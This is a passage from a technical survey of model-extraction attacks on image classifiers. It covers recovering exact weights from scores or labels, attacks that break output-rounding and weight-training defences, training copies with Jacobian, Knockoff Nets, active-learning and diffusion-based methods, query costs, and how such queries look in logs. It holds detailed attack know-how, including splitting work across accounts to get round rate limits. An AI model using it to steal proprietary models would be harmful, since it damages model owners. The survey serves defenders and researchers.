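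An attacker can reduce that error by making better use of each answer. Carlini and colleagues worked with a single output number, but a classifier with ten classes may return ten. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, compare the slopes of all the outputs on the two sides of a crease:

J₁ − J₂ = crᵀ.

J₁ and J₂ are the tables of slopes, r is the switching neuron's weights up to scale, and c holds one multiplier per class. Every class whose multiplier isn't zero provides another noisy measurement of the same weights. Combining these measurements gave more accurate signatures without extra queries, especially when the network used 32-bit arithmetic. This improves one step of the attack but isn't enough by itself to extract a large network.

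### What the attacker needs

The 2020 attack works only under several conditions, and researchers have since relaxed some of them.

Recovering weights from second differences relies on full numerical precision, because it requires subtracting almost equal numbers and the result depends on their last few digits. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the target calculates with 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, and returns the raw result. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that softmax probabilities also work, since the creases remain visible in them. Abad and colleagues tested signature recovery with 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Other attacks need only labels and look for dual points, where a crease meets a boundary between classes.

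The attacker must also be free to submit any list of numbers, whether or not it is a valid picture. Liu and colleagues let each input value range from −1,000 to 1,000. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a service that accepts only such files rules out both extreme values and very small steps. This probably makes the attack much harder, but neither Carlini and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues imposed that limit in their experiments. A restricted range also gives the attacker less to recover. Liu and colleagues explain that neurons that never switch within the range need no signatures, because they either contribute nothing or behave as part of a linear function.

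In 2020, attackers also had to know the network's architecture. Researchers have started to remove this requirement too, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) extends the work to convolutional networks with unknown architectures.

Carlini and colleagues considered only the ReLU fundamental to their method, because a network built from smooth functions has no creases. Other functions with a sharp bend cause little difficulty. Biswas and colleagues adapted the attack to the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, but their experiments relied on internal values that a real service would not return. A talk abstract from Nanyang Technological University, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (2025), describes an attack that recovers weights and biases from networks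 using smooth functions, either the sigmoid or the newer GELU and SiLU. The attack relies on these functions being almost linear outside a narrow range.

### Two defences that do not watch queries

Carlini and colleagues suggested stopping their attack by detecting it, adding noise to the model's calculations, or returning only labels. Later researchers looked for defenses that would let an owner keep returning useful scores to everyone.

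The simplest defense is to round the scores. The service returns f(x) rounded to the nearest multiple of a small number s, which hides the tiny differences that the attack measures. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja set s to 2⁻³¹, or about half a billionth. This stopped the original attack and changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion. But in 2026 the same researchers showed that an adapted attack could still recover networks from rounded outputs.

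Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed changing the weights instead. Their method, TraintoDefend, trains the network to minimise

L + λ Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²,

where L is the usual training error and the sum covers selected pairs of neurons in the same layer. The extra term pushes the weights of each pair closer together, and λ sets how strongly. The intention is that similar neurons will switch at almost the same inputs, so that an attacker measures a mixture of the two. The owner can apply this to the first layer alone, since the attack has to begin there, and the finished classifier needs no extra computation to answer a query. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours. But Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, adapted the attack and recovered every signature in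 the protected layer of all six digit networks they tested.

Neither measure is therefore reliable against an attacker who knows about it. Both can still force the attacker to change methods, and the owner can also monitor the queries while using either one.

### What the queries look like in a log

Attacking a linear classifier with random inputs leaves very little evidence, but extracting a ReLU network leaves a much more distinctive query log. Most of the inputs look like random noise, and some may contain values that no camera could produce. During the search for critical points, the inputs lie along straight lines. The attacker sends pairs of near-identical queries to measure the slope, and further queries at points between the pairs. Each new position on a line depends on the earlier answers.

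The attacker therefore sends a dense cluster of queries around each critical point. In the worked example, the attacker queried the point itself and took one step forward and one step back in three directions. For a first-layer neuron connected to all 784 pixels of a digit image, the attacker has to step in 784 directions, one for each pixel, and in 783 more to compare the signs. This takes 3,135 queries for one critical point, each differing from the central image by a tiny change to one or two pixels. If the neuron were connected to every value in a 224-by-224 colour photograph, it would take about 600,000. In deeper layers the attacker steps in random directions, so all the pixels change slightly at once.

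The attacker can send the queries within a cluster in any order, because none depends on the answers to others. Mixing queries from different clusters would hide the pattern from someone reading the log in sequence, but a monitor that stores a long enough query history could still find the near-duplicates. The volume is also hard to disguise on a single account, because extracting the digit-reading network in one day would take about 34 queries per second.

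## Recovering exact weights from labels, and from convolutional networks

An owner who returns only labels removes the measurement that score-based attacks depend on. The logits change slope at a crease, where a neuron switches on or off, but the label is usually the same on both sides, so an attacker who crosses one sees no change. The label changes only where two classes tie for the highest logit, and usually no neuron is switching there. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* that the researchers who developed the main score-based attacks all regarded returning only labels as a defence.

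Chen, Dong and colleagues then showed that labels can be enough. Their attack handled only two-class networks, and its running time grew roughly as

n · 2^(n² + n + k),

where n is the number of neurons and k the number of hidden layers. Four neurons in two layers need about 17 million steps. For 16 neurons, the number of steps has more than 80 digits.

### Following a class boundary to a bend

Carlini and colleagues (2024) found a much faster method that uses dual points, where a crease meets a boundary between classes. The boundary between two classes is flat inside each linear patch but bends where it crosses a crease, and an attacker can detect that bend from labels alone.

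The two-neuron network from the score-based attack shows how this works:

f(x) = 3 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 5).

Suppose the service now reports only whether the output is low (below 7), medium (7 to 10) or high (above 10). The attacker picks a low input and a medium one and repeatedly halves the gap between them to find a point on the boundary, say (0, 2). A second search nearby finds (0.5, 1.5). The attacker then follows the line through these points, checking that the label still differs between its two sides. This works as far as (1, 1). At (1.1, 0.9) the output is 7.9, so the label is "medium" on both sides of the line, and the boundary must have turned. Another search finds the boundary at (0.8, 0.3).

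The attacker next measures the direction of the boundary on each side of the bend. Near (0.5, 1.5), raising x₁ by 0.1 requires lowering x₂ by 0.1 to return to the boundary, so the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it, is (1, 1). Near (0.8, 0.3), raising x₁ by 0.02 requires raising x₂ by 0.07, so the normal is (7, −2). The two straight pieces, x₁ + x₂ = 2 and 7x₁ − 2x₂ = 5, meet at (1, 1), which is the dual point.

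For an image, the attacker has to repeat the step and the search for nearly every input value, on both sides of the bend, which uses most of the queries.

### Sorting the bends by neuron

A single dual point shows that a crease passes through (1, 1), but not the crease's direction. The boundary between "medium" and "high" bends at (2, 3). If the same neuron caused both bends, its crease is the line through the two points, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 = 0. This line gives the neuron's signature, which is its weights (2, −1) and bias −1, up to scale and sign.

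The attacker must therefore find out which dual points share a neuron. With d inputs, a crease has d − 1 dimensions, but the two flat pieces of boundary meet in a set with only d − 2. Two such sets from one first-layer neuron together span d − 1 dimensions, while sets from different neurons normally span all d. The attacker lists the directions in both sets and counts how many are independent. (The test needs more than two inputs, because any two points in a plane lie on a line.)

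For deeper layers, the attacker uses the layers already recovered to calculate the next layer's input, then runs the same test there. Some neurons are almost never active, so the attacker needs many dual points to observe the effect of every weight. In the network that Carlini and colleagues studied, a few thousand dual points were enough for the early layers, but later layers could require millions.

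### Voting on the sign

The attacker still doesn't know which side of a neuron's crease is the active one. To find out, Carlini and colleagues start at a dual point and walk along the class boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer bends it again. On the active side, the neuron's output adds to the changes reaching later layers, so the next bend tends to come sooner. Each dual point therefore counts as one vote for the side with the shorter walk.

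A single vote is weak evidence, because the other neurons in the layer are changing too. If a share ½ + δ of the votes agree, the number needed to keep the chance of error below α is

N ≥ ln(1/α) / (2δ²).

For 99% confidence, this comes to about 1,000 votes when 55% agree and about 100 when 65% agree.

### What the 2024 experiment left out

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on the CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters. They recovered most weights to 18 or more binary digits and correctly recovered the signs of all 832 hidden neurons. On a 256-core machine, finding the signatures took about 16 hours and finding the signs took about 8.5.

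These figures come from tests that used information an outsider would not have. For each layer, the researchers assumed that they had already extracted the earlier layers perfectly, so errors could not build up. They calculated the boundary's direction from the known weights instead of measuring it with queries. They also left out the time needed to sort the dual points by neuron, which they expected to take weeks. The target classifier labelled only 52% of test images correctly, when the best models had reached 99.5%.

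They later added a demonstration that used only queries, on a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, object that this network was artificial. Its designers had set the weight vectors at right angles to one another and adjusted the biases so that each neuron was active about half the time. Both choices make signs much easier to find than in a trained network.

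### Faster sorting and better signs

The sorting problem eased considerably in 2026. At a dual point, the normal on the active side equals the normal on the inactive side plus a multiple of the neuron's weights. In the example, (7, −2) = (1, 1) + 3 × (2, −1). Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, use this to estimate the weights from a single dual point. They scale the two normals to length 1, call them n₁ and n₂, and compute

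v = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂.

This removes the part of n₁ that lies along n₂. In a layer with many inputs, the remainder points almost along the neuron's weights. Two dual points probably belong to the same neuron if their estimates are nearly parallel, which one short calculation can check. Sorting 2,000 dual points this way took about a minute. Chen, Tang and colleagues estimate that the original test would have taken 847 hours.

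The estimate is less reliable in narrow layers, so there they use a slower test that compares the four normals from two dual points. On a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, this test helped them recover the second layer's signatures in 4.2 hours, but they recovered only 26 of the 64 signatures in the third layer. They also had to supply the true weights of the earlier layers, because the voting method of Carlini and colleagues got some signs wrong in the deeper layers when they reran it.

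Ito and colleagues replaced the vote with a calculation on normals that the attacker has already measured. The active-side normal includes the neuron's own weights, so it tends to line up more closely with the signature, in the same or the opposite direction. In the example, the cosine of the angle between (2, −1) and the normal is 0.98 on the active side and 0.32 on the other. Over many dual points, the side with the larger values is usually the active one. On a digit network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, 50 dual points per neuron gave the correct sign for 506 of the 510 neurons tested, compared with 337 for the walking method on the same points.

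If a network has more inputs than first-layer neurons, one dual point is usually enough to determine a first-layer neuron's sign. This is because the normal on the inactive side must be a combination of the other neurons' weights, while the normal on the active side usually isn't. In the example, (1, 1) is the other neuron's signature.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also compare signatures with normals in *Normal Alignment*. They combined this with an algebraic method and found all 512 signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 64 neurons. With the walking method instead, correcting the remaining errors would have taken up to 2⁵² guesses. Both this test and the 510-neuron comparison gave the attacker the correct signatures and earlier layers, so they measure only one step of an attack.

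### Whole networks from labels

Ito and colleagues then extracted complete trained networks using only labels. The four networks each had 784 inputs, either four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and about 14,000 parameters. Two classified handwritten digits, and the other two classified clothing in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures.

Better signs weren't enough for this, because the sorting test also makes mistakes. It can mistake neurons in a later layer, or a stretch of class boundary, for a neuron in the layer under attack. To catch the first mistake, Ito and colleagues predict where a supposed crease should meet the class boundary elsewhere and check whether the boundary bends there. To catch the second, they compare each candidate signature with the normals they have measured. Other weights stay hidden because the neuron feeding them is off wherever the target neuron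 switches. The attack recovers these from creases in the next layer.

They recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the targets on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs, but these inputs were random noise, not real pictures. The small error in the recovered weights is stronger evidence of success. With each neuron's weights scaled to length 1, the largest error in any hidden neuron was less than 0.00001.

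The same three researchers had earlier questioned whether label-only extraction runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. As Tang and colleagues summarise the objection, a neuron that is almost always active may switch so rarely that finding its crease takes exponentially many attempts. Ito and colleagues proposed recovering such neurons through the next layer too. A neuron that never switches off always passes its total on, so its weights merge with those of the next layer and affect the creases there. None of the four extracted networks appeared to contain a neuron that was always active, so those experiments did not test this remedy.

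### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer uses the same weights, called its kernel, at every position, so an attacker needs to recover them at only one. Max-pooling complicates the search because a neuron turning on or off affects the output only if every other neuron in its block is off. Pooling also produces a second kind of crease, where two neurons tie for the largest value in a block. A dual point there reveals the difference between the kernel at one position and the same kernel at another.

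Chen, Tang and colleagues give the example of a layer with 36 neurons pooled in blocks of four, which has 36 possible creases of the first kind and 54 of the second. An attacker who sorted dual points by crease might need 91 of them to be sure that two came from the same crease. Because all 90 creases depend on the same kernel, the researchers combine dual points from different creases. They can tell which position a dual point came from because the estimate v is close to zero outside the pixels that the kernel covers at that position.

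The sign is also easier to find, because no neuron in the block can have a positive total at a crease of the first kind. The attacker calculates the totals with the recovered kernel, and if any is positive, the sign is wrong.

They tested this on LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network from 1998, updated with ReLUs and max-pooling. Using only labels, they recovered both convolutional layers in 12.65 hours with about 2.1 billion (2^30.96) queries. Unlike in their tests on fully connected networks, they used the recovered first-layer weights to attack the second layer. The largest error in any recovered weight was about 2⁻³⁶.

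The result shows that max-pooling and label-only answers together do not protect a small convolutional block. It is far from a recovery of the whole classifier, because the convolutional layers contain only 2,572 of this network's 61,706 parameters (about 4%), and the researchers did not attack the fully connected layers, which contain the rest.

### Query counts as time and money

The running times in these papers are for attacks on networks in the researchers' own laboratories. An attacker targeting a real service also has to wait for answers and pay for them. The table assumes 100 queries a second and Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per thousand queries.

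| What the attack recovered | Answer | Queries | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader, one hidden layer of 128 | Scores | 3 million | 8 hours | $1,500 |
| LeNet-5, convolutional layers | Scores | 160 million | 19 days | $82,000 |
| CIFAR-10 network, eight layers of 8 | Scores | 930 million | 108 days | $465,000 |
| LeNet-5, convolutional layers | Label only | 2.1 billion | 240 days | $1 million |
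| Digit or clothing network, four layers of 16 | Label only | 5.3 billion | 1.7 years | $2.7 million |
| Digit or clothing network, six layers of 16 | Label only | 106 billion | 33 years | $53 million |

The two LeNet-5 rows give the fairest idea of what an owner gains by withholding scores. The label-only attack needed about 13 times as many queries as the score-based one, an earlier attack that Chen, Tang and colleagues use for comparison. Withholding scores would therefore make the theft slower and more expensive, but an attacker with enough money could still afford it.

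A rate limit has a bigger effect. At one query a second, the label-only attack on LeNet-5 would take 66 years. An attacker could get around the limit by splitting the work across many accounts, because each dual point comes from a separate search and the searches can run in parallel.

The fully connected networks in the table have little commercial value, since anyone could train a comparable digit classifier on public data in minutes. These attacks matter mainly for what the method may later make possible.

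### From LeNet-5 to a deployed network

Larger images alone would require far more queries. LeNet-5 takes 1,024 inputs, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, or 147 times as many. The attacker has to run a separate search for almost every input to measure a normal. If everything else stayed the same, the attack on LeNet-5 would take about 300 billion queries at this image size, or 97 years at 100 queries a second. A deeper network would probably need more dual points as well, though an attacker might find a way to measure normals with fewer queries.

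Modern classifiers also have parts that these targets lacked, and they would not all hinder an attacker equally:

- Batch normalisation rescales the values between layers. Once training ends, it is only a fixed multiplication and addition, so an attacker can treat it as part of the neighbouring weights.
- Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. The network remains piecewise linear and class boundaries still bend at creases. But each layer's input also reaches later layers by a second route, which makes it harder to remove one layer at a time.
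- Attention, the main operation in vision transformers, multiplies together values that all depend on the image. Layer normalisation divides by such a value. The resulting class boundaries are generally curved, so an attacker can't look for a bend between flat pieces.
- Reduced precision limits how closely a search can locate a boundary. The label-only attacks assume high-precision arithmetic. Abad and colleagues did recover signatures from 16-bit networks, but they used scores.

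Like the score-based attacks, these attacks assume that the service accepts any list of numbers as input. For most owners, accepting only ordinary image files is probably a stronger obstacle than any detail of the architecture, and it does not inconvenience honest clients.

Keeping the architecture secret gives less protection. Carlini, Chen, Tang, Ito and their colleagues all assume that the attacker knows it, but the owner may have started from a public model that the attacker can recognise. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* drops this assumption, and its title suggests that the method also does not depend on the type of answer the classifier returns.

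### What the queries look like in a log

Label-only extraction leaves far more evidence than score-based extraction because it takes more queries. Ito and colleagues used about 265,000 queries for each dual point, whereas an attacker with scores needs about 3,000 to measure a first-layer critical point on an image of the same size. They collected 20,000 dual points for each of the smaller networks and 400,000 for each of the larger ones.

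To find one dual point, the attacker starts with two random inputs that receive different labels and runs a binary search between them. Almost all the later queries lie close to one short stretch of class boundary. Many differ from a central input in only one or two pixels, and as each search narrows, the returned labels switch back and forth between the same two classes. An honest client might occasionally send an image near a boundary, but would have no reason to send thousands of near-copies of it.

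An attacker can mix the searches for different dual points or spread them over several accounts. But within a single search, each query depends on the previous answer, so the attacker cannot prepare the whole sequence in advance. Even an account used to find only one dual point would send hundreds of thousands of closely related queries.

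## Training a working copy from the answers

An attacker can often train a copy on the target's answers instead of recovering its exact weights. This works on large networks that nobody has extracted exactly, and the most efficient attacks take thousands of queries rather than millions or billions.

Juuti and colleagues set out the usual procedure:

1. Collect some seed images, send them to the target and record its answers.
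2. Choose an architecture and training settings for the copy, and train it on the images and answers.
3. Use the copy to make or choose new images, and send those to the target.
4. Add the new answers to the collection and train the copy again.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the query budget runs out.

An attacker with enough suitable images can stop after the second step. The methods differ mainly in where the attacker gets the images, which also determines what a defender will find in the log.

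### Small steps from known images

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), designed a method for an attacker with only a few natural images per class. In each round, the attacker makes one new image x′ from every image x already in the collection:

x′ = x + λ · sign( ∇ₓ L(F(x), c) ).

F is the copy, c is the label the target gave to x, and L is the copy's error on that label. The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the error grows as each pixel value rises. A table of such slopes is called a Jacobian, which gives the method its name. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount λ, usually a tenth of the brightness range. This pushes the image towards one of the copy's class boundaries. The target's label for the new image helps to show whether the target's boundary lies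 in the same place, and retraining moves the copy's boundary if it doesn't.

The collection doubles in every round. Juuti and colleagues started with 100 handwritten digits from MNIST and reached 102,400 queries after ten rounds. With label-only answers, the copy's agreement with the target was 95.1%, on a measure that gives every class equal weight. On German traffic signs, which come in 43 classes, the same method reached only 16.9% agreement after about 111,000 queries.

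Juuti and colleagues improved both results, partly by training the copy better. Tuning the learning rate and training length on the seed images raised agreement on digits from 40.0% to 82.9% before they sent any synthetic images. To make synthetic images, they also stepped towards randomly chosen classes, because the original steps can double back and produce near-duplicates. Agreement on digits rose to 97.9%. The best result for traffic signs, 62.5%, came from randomly shifting the colours of the seed images, which doesn't use the copy.

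Natural seed images were essential. When Juuti and colleagues tried an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that starts from random inputs, 102,400 queries that returned full probabilities produced a copy with 6.3% agreement on real digits, no better than guessing.

The Jacobian method was meant for preparing adversarial images, and even a mediocre copy can be good enough for that. The traffic-sign copy with 16.9% agreement produced targeted adversarial images that worked on the original classifier 41.1% of the time. Researchers now use the method mainly as a baseline, as in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026).

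### Large sets of ordinary photographs

Knockoff Nets, an attack by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), uses a large public collection of photographs that may be unrelated to the target's task. A traffic-sign classifier returns scores even for a photograph of a kitchen, and those scores reflect the colours and shapes it associates with each sign. The attacker sends each photograph once, then trains a copy on the returned scores, starting from a public model of everyday objects.

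Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, reproduced the attack with 100,000 ImageNet photographs and full probabilities.

| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 256 classes | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| Bird species, 200 classes | 77.2% | 70.9% |
| Eye disease in retina images, 5 classes | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 98.1% | 94.8% |
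| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 94.6% | 88.2% |

Amazon charged $1,300 per million queries for image recognition at the time, according to *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (2019). At that price, the queries for each of these copies would have cost $130.

The copy learns little about classes that the target rarely assigns to the photographs. The CIFAR-10 target labelled few ImageNet photographs "horse", and the copy recognised 79% of horses, compared with 96% for the target. The collection also has to be varied. When Atli and colleagues used retina images to copy the other four classifiers, the copies' accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 41.9%.

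Photographs of the right classes work much better, even without scores. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 97.1% accuracy using only the labels it returned. The table shows agreement between the copy and the original for three sources of images.

| Query images | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 itself | 82.7% | 92.3% | 95.4% |
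| CINIC-10, a harder collection with the same classes | 73.4% | 86.4% | 91.8% |
| Pictures made with Stable Diffusion | 67.1% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

A deeper copy reached 96.8% using 45,000 CIFAR-10 images as queries, fewer than the 50,000 in that dataset's training set. The queries would have cost less than $60 at Amazon's 2019 price.

### Letting the copy choose

An attacker with more images than queries can use active learning to decide which images to send. After training a first copy on a small batch, the attacker runs it on the remaining images and sends the target those the copy classifies least confidently. If the copy is confident about an image, the target would probably give the same label, and training on that answer would change the copy little. ActiveThief, by Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), is the best-known attack of this kind.

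Oliynyk and colleagues tested active learning on their Stable Diffusion pictures, again with label-only answers. Against a CIFAR-10 target trained from scratch, choosing 10,000 pictures this way gave 78.6% agreement, compared with 73.4% when choosing at random. With 1,000 queries, the effect ranged from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 1.8, depending on the target. A copy trained on so few answers may not be good enough to rank the remaining pictures.

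Other comparisons also show uneven gains. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared ActiveThief and Knockoff Nets, with 10,000 queries each, against five classifiers. When the copy and target started from the same public model, ActiveThief was one or two points better on three tasks and about two points worse on the other two. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) found that active learning helped only marginally against commercial services and sometimes made results worse.

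### Images from a generator

In a data-free attack, the attacker collects no images and queries the target with artificial ones. The first successful versions trained a generator network from scratch, as a game between the generator G and the copy F:

min over F, max over G: E_z[ D( T(G(z)), F(G(z)) ) ].

T is the target, z is a list of random numbers that the generator G turns into an image, and D measures how much the copy's answer differs from the target's. The generator learns to make images on which the two answers differ, and the copy learns to match the target on those images. To train the generator, the attacker needs to know how the target's answer changes with each pixel. An outsider can't calculate this, so methods such as DFME, by Truong, Maini and colleagues (2021), estimate it by altering an image slightly and querying again.

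Data-free copying can take millions of queries. In a comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, the most accurate data-free copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 94.0% accuracy, against the target's 95.5%, after 20 million queries that returned full probabilities. The best copy made from labels alone reached 87.9% after eight million queries. At Amazon's 2019 price, the queries would have cost $26,000 and $10,400, respectively.

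A service can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs by explaining its answers. If it returns a map of how strongly each pixel influenced the result, the attacker no longer has to estimate that influence. In an experiment described in *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use explanations, 2.5 million queries with such maps produced a CIFAR-10 copy with 81.1% accuracy. DFME needed 20 million queries for a comparable copy.

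Since 2025, researchers have replaced the untrained generator with public text-to-image models. These attacks still count as data-free because the attacker collects no photographs, although the text-to-image model was trained on a vast number of them. The attacker only has to know the target's class names.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a church" and trained a copy on them, using the class names as labels. They then sent some of the pictures to the target and trained the copy further on the labels it returned. With 5,000 queries, their copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier was 81.5% accurate, while copies made by five older generator attacks were 10% to 13% accurate, close to chance. With 200,000 queries, their copy reached 87.9%. The older label-only attack had needed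 eight million queries to reach the same accuracy.

But the copy had been 80.6% accurate before its first query. The 5,000 queries therefore added about one point, and the rest of its accuracy came from the image model. Queries helped more on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, where 150,000 of them raised accuracy from 45.5% to 60.5%.

StolenLoRA also uses a language model to vary the prompts, so that each class appears in different settings, poses and lighting. Each picture's class name serves as a provisional label. The attacker queries the target only about pictures where the copy's prediction differs from this label or has low confidence. The targets were vision transformers that Wang and colleagues had adapted with LoRA, a technique that leaves a large public model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. With 10,000 queries, the copy of a classifier for indoor scenes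 was 82.6% accurate, against 85.5% for the target. With the same number of queries, DFME's copies were less than 3% accurate on all five tasks.

Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, search the images that Stable Diffusion can produce for ones that leave the target uncertain, then query many slight variants of each. On photographs of house numbers, they report 52.1% agreement after 2,000 label-only queries and 92.4% after 100,000. These results need independent confirmation because the search relies on the target's probabilities, which label-only answers do not include, and because the figures for rival attacks conflict with other work. The paper reports 62.3% agreement for DFME on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 label-only queries, but Shi and colleagues found DFME near chance after 5,000.

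An attacker who tests the copy on generated pictures can also overestimate how well it matches the target. In one experiment by Oliynyk and colleagues, the copy agreed with the target on 97.5% of generated test pictures but only 74.0% of real photographs.

### What helps the attacker

A pretrained model gives the attacker a large advantage, especially when queries are scarce. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a small copy that Oliynyk and colleagues trained from scratch reached 48.2% agreement, while a pretrained ResNet-18 reached 82.7%. The two models also differed in architecture, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

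Starting from the same public model as the target helps even more. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Knockoff Nets copied the bird classifier with 71.0% accuracy when both models had the same starting point, and with 6.8% when they did not. StolenLoRA's accuracy fell less, from 73.2% to 50.1%. Someone planning to copy an adapted model would therefore benefit from first using the attack by Maho and colleagues, which can identify a public model from a few hundred labels.

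The value of scores depends on the task and the images. Juuti and colleagues gained at most three points of agreement from full probabilities when they had natural images of the right kind. Atli and colleagues, who used unrelated photographs, often lost much more when they gave them up:

| Target's task | Copy's accuracy from probabilities | Copy's accuracy from labels |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 256 classes | 68.5% | 41.9% |
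| Bird species, 200 classes | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Eye disease, 5 classes | 59.3% | 54.7% |

They concluded that having only labels is a greater handicap when there are many classes, because one label out of 200 leaves out more of the information in the probabilities. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't fit this explanation well, since that copy lost more than 17 points with only ten classes.

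The copy's architecture also matters. In Juuti and colleagues' tests, copies at least as complex as the target almost always had the highest agreement with it. Simpler copies did worse, and further rounds of queries sometimes reduced their agreement to below its starting level. A mismatch in architecture also made adversarial images less effective. For example, images made using a one-layer copy of a three-layer target succeeded 85% less often than those made using a three-layer copy.

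Oliynyk and colleagues argue that the copy's architecture should suit the attacker's data rather than match the target's. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 copies matched the target's predictions more often than copies using the larger ResNet-34, even when the target was itself a ResNet-34. With 45,000 images, the larger network did better. Liang and colleagues found that architecture made little difference when copying commercial services, and that pretraining mattered more. An attacker probably needs a network large enough for the task, but doesn't need to know the target's exact design.

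More accurate targets are also easier to copy. When Oliynyk and colleagues used the same architecture for copy and target, the copy agreed with the target 90.6% of the time if the target was 91.8% accurate, and 96.8% of the time if it was 97.1% accurate. The copies reproduced 95% to 98% of the targets' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their mistakes.

### How realistic the threat is

In a paper subtitled "Real Threat or Boogeyman?", Atli and colleagues objected that Knockoff Nets had succeeded under favorable conditions: the copy and the target both built on pretrained models, the attacker had a large and varied set of photographs, and the service returned every probability. The attack weakened when they removed any one of these conditions. Against small networks trained from scratch, for instance, the copy's accuracy fell to 54.5% for traffic signs and 61.4% for CIFAR-10, compared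 with 91.5% and 84.5% for the targets. They expected the attack to work less well against real services too, since Google's returned at most 20 of more than 10,000 possible labels.

An attacker who knows what a classifier is for can collect suitable photographs. Atli and colleagues concluded that such an attacker could copy complex models without being detected.

Oliynyk and colleagues later found evidence for this. Their attacker saw only labels, and one of the targets was a CIFAR-10 classifier trained from scratch. With 45,000 photographs from CINIC-10, the copy still reached 89.6% agreement with the target. Suitable images can evidently make up for missing scores and for a target that isn't based on a public model. The copy was pretrained, but this is a realistic assumption because anyone can download a pretrained model.

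Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *D-ADD*, raise the opposite objection, that attackers with enough images from the target's domain could train a comparable classifier themselves and would have no reason to steal one. The copy that was 80.6% accurate before its first query supports this view for everyday objects, which almost anyone can label.

The argument is weaker for specialised tasks, because the attacker's images have no labels. Grading a retina image requires a trained person, while the target model would grade it for a fraction of a cent. A model's owner is probably most at risk when suitable images are easy to obtain but expert labels are expensive.

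A copy with high agreement can still differ from the target in other respects. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) compared many copies that agreed with the target about equally often, on tasks that included medical imaging. The copies differed considerably on other measures, such as how fairly they treated different groups of people. A copy could therefore have most of the target's accuracy but lack other qualities that the target's owner had tested for.

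### Measurements on commercial services

Liang and colleagues tried to copy real services that classify emotions in photographs of faces, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Face++. They sent four-fifths of a public face collection to each service, trained a copy from scratch on the scores it returned, and measured how often the copy agreed with the service on the remaining photographs. On the RAF-DB collection, agreement ranged from 63.5% for Amazon to 84.0% for Microsoft. Part of the difference may be because Amazon used eight emotion classes and the others used seven.

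These copies are less faithful than the best copies of laboratory models, but emotions are also harder to tell apart than CIFAR-10's ten classes. In these experiments, some laboratory results didn't carry over to deployed services. Adding adversarial images to the queries, as the Jacobian method does, barely changed agreement or reduced it. Coarser scores weakened the attack without stopping it. The services also rejected images of random noise, which would hinder an attacker whose generator starts out untrained.

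Liang and colleagues also analysed more than 1.7 million queries made to commercial services between 2020 and 2022, covering faces and text. They found that updates to a service could change how well an attack worked, and suspected that the companies had invested little in protecting their models. The study predates the attacks that use text-to-image models, and there seem to be no comparable measurements of current vision services.

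There seems to be no public record of a criminal or a competitor copying an image classifier by querying it. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues highlight a real-world case of a different kind, a $35 million fraud that used an imitated voice. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, since a thief has no reason to announce a copy and an owner who doesn't monitor queries may never learn of it.

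### Traces in the log

Attacks that build each image from an earlier one leave the clearest traces. In the Jacobian method, the distances between images cluster around a few values because the attacker uses a fixed step size. Querying with photographs doesn't produce this clustering. When Mei and colleagues sent CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the distances between the photographs looked much like those between an honest client's images.

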